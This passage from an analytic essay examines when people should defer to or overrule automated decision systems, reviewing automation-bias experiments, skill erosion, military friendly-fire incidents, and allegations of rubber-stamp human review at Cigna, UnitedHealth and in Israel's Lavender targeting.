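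People can also defer too readily. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour cells with AI assistance. In 67 cases they abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Telling these experts to trust the AI less might have prevented some of the 38 errors, but also some of the 29 improvements.

### Where the accuracy argument fails

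The insurer's calculation treats every error as equally bad. Suppose that all 10,000 decisions are refusals to pay for urgent surgery, and that wrongly refusing an operation is ten times as bad as wrongly paying for one. The reviewer's 30 corrections then prevent as much harm as 300 wrongful payments would do, and she causes only 199, so her review is worthwhile. At her error rates, review is worthwhile whenever a wrong refusal is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a wrong payment. If she reviewed decisions to pay instead, her mistakes would be wrongful refusals, and with the same ratio she would do much more harm than good. Somebody has to choose the ratio, as the kidney researchers did when they set β.

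The second premise fails if the person has information that the system lacks. In the radiology experiment, the AI had no access to the clinical history, and seeing it reduced the gap between the radiologists and the specialists by 4.0%. The best bail judges also seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. But the weaker judges had the same kind of information and used it badly, for example by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address. Extra information therefore justifies overruling a system only if the person can use it well.

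Errors that the person and the system share are harder to deal with. The reviewer may have missed some of the 20 remaining errors because she and the system relied on the same misprinted date. Guo and colleagues' γ cannot reveal these errors because it covers only disagreements. The system's measured error rate may also be too low if the people who established the correct answers tended to make the same mistakes as the system. The accuracy argument would then overestimate the system's accuracy. The radiology study has a version of this problem, since its five specialists judged the same images as the AI and had no definitive test for most of the diseases.

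Finally, an average error rate may be a poor guide to unusual cases. The system might get 20 out of 100 claims from a burst dam wrong, even with an overall error rate of 0.5%. At her usual rates, the reviewer would correct 12 of these errors and introduce one or two, so she should overrule the system when she disagrees with it on these claims, but defer to it on ordinary ones. However, every claim is unusual in some way, so she could use this as an excuse to overrule the system whenever she likes. The insurer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which kinds of claim to treat as exceptions, then checking a sample of her reversals.

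### Whether deference wrongs the person who defers

Jovchevski and colleagues object to some deference for reasons other than accuracy. They distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. In the weak form, a person never looks at the evidence, which may be negligent. In the strong form, she looks at it but follows the system anyway, which they argue can undermine her autonomy and her duty to exercise judgement.

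In one example, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. An experienced radiologist notices the nodule's irregular edges and the patient's long history of smoking, and judges that it is probably not benign. If he discharges the patient because he considers the system more authoritative, he acts against his own belief and therefore does not act autonomously.

This argument has a gap. The radiologist may think that the nodule looks suspicious, remember that the system is usually right when it disagrees with him, and conclude that the nodule is probably benign. He has changed his mind for a reason, and his beliefs are consistent. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument does not cover people who are unsure of their own judgement. For this group, they propose testing whether people trust the system less when its errors recur. People who do not may have stopped properly exercising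 the capacity to revise their beliefs.

Their argument from duty is more persuasive. They say that a person is involved in life-and-death decisions to make sure somebody considers the reasons in the particular case. Someone who sees evidence that the system is wrong, but defers to it because it is usually right, does not fulfill that duty. They consider an error made this way morally worse than the same error by a machine with open authority to decide alone.

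A hospital that employs someone to exercise judgement can reasonably complain if she does not, but whether it should have given her that role is a separate question. If her judgement would cause more deaths than it prevented, patients have a strong reason to want the system to decide, and the hospital should say openly that the system makes the decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify in a reasonable time.

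Their example of a loan officer is a clearer case of over-reliance. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. An AI labels her high-risk. He knows its training data contained too few gig workers, but defers because it has generally been accurate. He had a specific reason to doubt the system here, so deferring was unreasonable even if only accuracy matters.

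### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for a person if it is much better placed than she is to know about a subject and can help her learn about it. Zagzebski holds that the judgement of such an authority should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify as authorities but rejects this kind of deference to them. Users may wrongly assume that an accurate system has already considered everything they know, and it shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who accepts an unexplained verdict in place of her own reasoning also gets no new reasons to replace the ones she gave up.

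Lange proposes that people should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

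These reasons for reconsidering fit the insurer's arithmetic well, because they apply to cases where the system's average accuracy is a poor guide. The last is the easiest to abuse, since the weaker bail judges presumably thought they had such reasons too. Reconsidering can also mean a second examination, which is often safer than overruling the system.

Other philosophers deny that AI systems are experts. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that the systems lack, so they reject the view that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on it. Boisseau makes a similar argument. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that comparing AI with experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which does not require AI to be an expert.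 They also suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The accuracy argument does not depend on who is right in this dispute. The reviewer can defer to the insurer's system if its record covers the case in front of her, just as a patient can believe a blood test. The dispute matters more for trust. According to *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023), philosophers of science largely accept that scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If a medical specialist advises the reviewer to refuse a claim, she can ask him to defend his advice, and he may face consequences if it was careless. The system cannot face consequences, so if she defers to it, a person still has to answer for the refusal.

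## Why people stop checking

A reviewer may defer to the insurer's system because she has compared its track record with her own. Many people who accept a machine's answer have just stopped checking, without making any such comparison. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and divide the resulting mistakes into two types. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the refusal of a claim despite a document in the file that contradicts the decision. They make errors of omission when they miss something the system did not flag, such as a forged invoice in a claim that it passed as routine.

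### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students sat at a computer and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

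Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of them, announced nothing for six, and gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted for the other six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

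Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on which events the aid gets wrong, since a missed engine fire matters more than a late radio call.

On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain these errors. However, those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

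Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also reports that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Reviewers may therefore sincerely give an auditor a wrong account of what they checked.

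### Looking for something that is almost never there

One of the insurer's reviewers reads 96 claims a day, and the system gets 0.5% of claims wrong, so she comes across an error about once every two days. Psychologists have studied this kind of work using visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

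Trained professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though some of these misses occurred because the images were hard to read.

People stop checking partly out of habit. Someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times starts to give that answer faster, sometimes before she has finished looking. Boredom also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their attention drifted.

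If the rates in Wolfe's experiment applied to insurance claims, a reviewer who met about 106 errors in a working year would miss 32 of them, compared with seven if errors were common. These numbers are only illustrative, because reading a file for five minutes is different from scanning an image. The reviewer is also never told when she has missed an error, so a day on which she overlooked one looks the same to her as a day without any.

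Making the system more accurate makes her job harder. If its error rate fell to 0.05%, she would come across an error about once every 21 working days, and would have even less reason to expect one in the next file.

Drivers of partly automated cars have the same problem. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to supervise. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that he wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails or calls. Within weeks, another driver died in a collision after Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that this driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

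### Time, effort and apparent objectivity

Checking takes time and concentration. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total. One experiment varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion, and how long they then had to decide. People's answers moved closer to the AI's when they had less time to decide, and they relied more on their own judgement when they had more time to study the problem first. Time pressure had less effect on spatial reasoning problems, which involve more logic.

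In another experiment, recruiters used an AI dashboard to choose between candidates. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Highly condensed charts led recruiters to check less, although their decisions were no worse. In an experiment that recorded brain activity, people relied more on the AI when a decision was difficult and their mental workload was higher, which is often when an organisation most wants a second opinion.

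People may also treat a machine's advice as more objective than a colleague's. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 150 senior executives made decisions about research investments. AI advice improved the decisions, but the executives overestimated its reliability, apparently because it seemed objective. In another study, however, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality if they thought it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. The insurer's reviewers could therefore say in a survey that they are sceptical of the system, even though they almost never overrule it.

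Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

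| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, and the 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, but it cannot be used to predict how many cancers a particular hospital would miss.

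Romeo and Conti discuss three studies that did not find automation bias. In one, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts after seeing an algorithm's scores. They were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the name sounded Dutch. They used the algorithm selectively, to support a judgement they were already inclined to make, so telling them to trust it less would not necessarily have made them fairer.

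### Teachers and harsh grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts would correct an obvious mistake. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been graded 5 out of 10, and asked what grade it deserved. The sheet marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher was also told, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

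When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 for those who thought an AI had. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the estimated effect of the AI label to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The teachers did badly even when they thought a colleague, rather than an AI, had set the grade. The sheet showed which answers were correct, yet their grades were still well over a point from the fair grade. This suggests that much of the problem was reluctance to change any grade that somebody had already given. The AI label made this worse only for harsh grades.

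The reason is less clear. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper's statistical analysis supports this, since the teachers' view of the grader's ability accounts for most of the effect. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with that analysis. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

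The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as one of the most striking results. The paper presents it more cautiously because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap.

### Doctors and language models

The aid in the 1999 experiment made scripted errors that the students could have caught by glancing at a gauge. A language model gives its advice in fluent sentences, and checking it can require medical knowledge. Recent trials suggest that professionals, too, follow a model's incorrect advice.

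*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

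Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed recommendations had errors in only three of the six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. But the first group had correct advice on those three cases, so some of the difference comes from that help rather than from harm done by the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse flawed advice was than no advice. It also did not measure errors of omission separately, and the evidence on those still comes mainly from studies of older tools.

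Other studies of doctors found no such effect, or the opposite problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which a trained classifier did little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show whether they noticed when it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues likewise gave an AI's predictions too little weight. A hospital cannot assume that its doctors trust AI too much or too little, so it has to test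 them both on cases where the AI is wrong and on cases where it is right.

### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it. Designers automate the routine work, then expect an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills deteriorate because she rarely uses them. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than the routine work required. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but later generations will not have had that experience.

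Pilots are a common example. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's responses stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report that the accident raised concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills. But the crew also faced many warnings in quick succession, which made the situation very hard to understand, so loss of skill was at most one of the causes. Kahn and colleagues also note that automation has made flying much safer overall.

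Researchers have recently begun to measure loss of skill in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors still did some examinations without it. In those examinations, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so differences between the patients or changes in workload could explain some of the decline.

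*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI detection later scored better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so the result may reflect differences in talent. Both results may also be right, because a beginner may learn what a growth looks like from the highlighted examples, while an experienced doctor may get used to waiting for the highlight.

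If Bainbridge is right, the insurer's current reviewers can catch errors partly because they used to decide claims themselves. The insurer could preserve this ability by regularly giving each reviewer some claims without the system's answer. It could also compare these independent decisions with the system's.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Organisations can also train people to defer to automated systems. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with very similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify a target and fire without human action, or leave the decision to the crew.

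During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was running in a semi-automatic mode, and a person had confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

Several of the Army's choices made this more likely. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Its training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot had also been considered a success in the Gulf War of 1991. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system without question. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, the software and the operating procedures. An operator who confirmed a wrong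 target was doing roughly what the Army had prepared him to do, so it would be misleading to blame the deaths only on a psychological weakness.

The Navy took the opposite approach. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, and its training manual warned them that the identification equipment might malfunction. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship that was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, even though AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian one.

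A handful of incidents in different wars cannot establish which policy is safer. Patriot crews also had good reason to act fast, because hesitating over a real missile could have killed them. The Army erred by training crews for that situation and then using them where friendly aircraft were a more likely target.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to hold people accountable for their accuracy. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both types when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who had not been held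 accountable.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In the experiment with recruiters, emphasising their responsibility did not make them check more, but telling them about possible AI errors did. Imposed accountability may affect pilots less than students in a laboratory because pilots always know that they will have to answer for a crash, whereas students have little at stake until somebody makes them accountable.

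Skitka also tested whether training, reminders or working in pairs reduced errors among 144 students in the same flight simulator. Working with a partner did not reduce errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Training that explained the two types of error reduced errors of commission, in which students followed a wrong instruction, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 (43%), but had no effect on errors of omission.

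Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment that compared ordinary explanations with this method and two others that forced people to think or wait. As a group, the three methods led people to follow wrong advice less often than explanations did, and they worked as well as explanations when the AI was right. People liked them less because they took more effort. A separate study found that people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

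Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also cause problems. In a medical study in the review, some doctors stuck to their initial answer when the AI disagreed. Others became too trusting after the AI confirmed their answer a few times. The method also saves the insurer no time, since a reviewer has to work through each claim as if there were no system. It makes more sense for refusals of surgery than for windscreen repairs.

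Explanations have often failed to help people judge automated decisions. The review covers experiments in which they increased people's trust without improving their accuracy, and others in which complicated explanations added to the workload. When an AI highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram, radiologists did better if the AI was right, but if it was wrong they tended to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A plain warning that the system can be wrong may help more. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people found more cancers when the researchers presented the computer's prompts as fallible.

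Organisations can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to a search task meant to reduce misses of rare targets, including pairing people up and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people read every image.

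When real errors are rare, a few extra false alarms can cancel the benefit of planting errors. If planted errors raised the share of real errors that the insurer's reviewer catches from 70% to 90%, she would catch only one more per 1,000 claims. If she also wrongly overturned two more correct decisions per 1,000, the insurer would be worse off, unless a second examiner checked the decisions she disagreed with.

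The most promising recent remedy directs people's attention to particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors who had AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, together with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the parts separately, but the traffic light was specific to each recommendation, whereas the "Verify" label appeared on every instruction and so did not help students find the wrong ones.

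However, the researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. If those models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to check it.

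## Human approval without real review

An insurer whose reviewers have stopped checking can still tell its customers that a person approves every refusal. Its records will support this claim, since each refusal carries a reviewer's name and a timestamp. But if the reviewer lacked the time, information or authority to change the outcome, her approval was a nominal review, and the insurer recorded a check she could not carry out.

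Training may correct over-reliance. Nominal review is a different problem, because the reviewer has no real chance to use the evidence, and whoever designed the reviewer's job has to fix it. A review is nominal if even one necessary condition, such as time, expertise or authority, is missing. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group when it adopted its grading formula in 2020, but that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied it. More time or expertise would not have given the group that power.

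### How approval becomes a formality

Approval without real review often starts when reviewers have too many decisions to check, as the insurer's ten reviewers would if they had to approve every claim. Reviewers then tolerate the arrangement because they defer to a system that is nearly always right, and those who approve everything seldom hear about its mistakes. Their incentives may also discourage them from checking decisions even when they have time.

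In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an official who can override an AI system. If he overrides it and is wrong, he takes the blame personally, so he would much prefer to let the AI decide and blame it if things go badly. They add that bureaucrats already take refuge in procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one is at fault, and that the judgement of a provably disinterested machine could protect them even better.

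The size of this effect depends on how unequal the blame is. Suppose a reviewer believes that the system is wrong about a claim with probability *q*. A wrong approval would cost her *A* in blame, and a wrong override would cost her *B*. To protect herself, she should override only if

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the reviewer's penalties for a wrong override and a wrong approval are equal, she overrides whenever the system is more likely wrong than right, which also minimizes errors. If the penalty for a wrong override is nine times as large, she overrides only when she is more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. If she can blame the system for every wrong approval, her penalty for one, *A*, is zero and she never overrides.

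Managers can increase *B* further. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued. Many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

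### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published internal records from the US health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a process called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", relies on a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them. Software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with the list and sends any claim that does not match to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Former employees said that the medical directors signed refusals of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

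One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patients' records and use their expertise before refusing a claim on medical grounds, as laws and regulations in many states require. Former executives said a proper refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a cheap test had often cost less than refusing it. When Cigna decided to add a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Properly reviewing each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

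Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, with no AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that PxDx pays most of the claims it handles automatically and that the claims refused through it are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It also said that the process starts only after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and that most patients owe nothing extra.

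Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. A matching rule can be sensible, and Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, said PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. The records do not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. But if the software's rule decided each case, the medical director was signing for a medical judgement that nobody had made.

The two sides also disagree about pressure on the doctors. A follow-up article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, reports that Cigna shared a monthly dashboard with more than 70 medical directors, who could compare their output with their colleagues'. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *More on Cigna's Reviews of Claims*, former medical director Debbie Day alleges that speed helped determine raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors and that it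 expects them to review claims thoroughly and independently.

Cigna is still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx, according to Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026).

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is harder to judge because the company says its doctors review each refusal. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict instead of doctors to end payment for care in nursing facilities.

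The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay. Potter reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs it, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target could make the prediction determine how long patients stay, even if every employee kept the formal power to depart from it.

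UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure, they refer the patient to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. According to the company, only these physicians refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict", a program that helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge.

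The memorandum also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. The program could therefore affect which patients are considered for refusal, and when, even if no physician looks at its prediction. Whether that matters depends on how thoroughly physicians review the cases they receive.

Potter traces nH Predict's often-quoted "90% error rate" to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer much about the other 9,980 refusals from the 18 reversals.

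A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence of a change, but naviHealth took over the reviews when nH Predict came into use, so it is unclear which of the two caused the increase.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims rest on the insurance contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that customers would have paid less had they known that UnitedHealth would substitute nH Predict for the promised review. The case therefore depends on whether the human review was real, regardless of the program's accuracy.

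The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program, and of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to produce the source code, data or rules. These choices are sensible for investigating whether human review was only nominal, since staff targets may reveal more about that than code would.

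The court has not yet decided the main question, whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, it let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. At that point, the plaintiffs did not yet have permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers.

### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation of nominal review concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the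 target was a man.

According to the report, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists after a manual check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The sample could not identify them, and nobody can reverse a killing. Checking that a target is male would catch only the errors in which Lavender had picked a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had his old phone, two of the mistakes the officers described.

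The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts conflict more over what Lavender does than over the review, because officers under pressure may not carry out an independent examination that a directive requires. In November 2024 a UN special committee criticised the military's AI-assisted targeting for minimal human oversight. To find out whether officers carried out the examination, an investigator would need logs showing what intelligence each officer opened, how long they spent on it and how many names they rejected.

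### Whether requiring a reviewer makes things worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can contribute to the harm they are meant to prevent. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found little evidence of this. Requiring human oversight therefore leaves an algorithm's flaws in place while making the algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

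Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

Green's argument is weaker if an agency might have used the same algorithm without any reviewer, since even a weak reviewer may then prevent some harm. It is strongest where the system could not be used without the promise of human review. Cigna may be an example, because many states require a doctor to review medical refusals, and Cigna could hardly have issued them without the doctors' signatures.

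In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it does not have. The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, whose operator receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back. But people also use "in the loop" for a colleague who is copied on emails but need not act. A company can use the phrase for either arrangement, and customers will tend to imagine the first.

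They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports this. If there is no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. This advice is more useful than their objection to the metaphor. A reviewer who can send a claim back for a new decision is part of something like a loop, and renaming her role would not give her more time to review it.

### When a reviewer does catch errors

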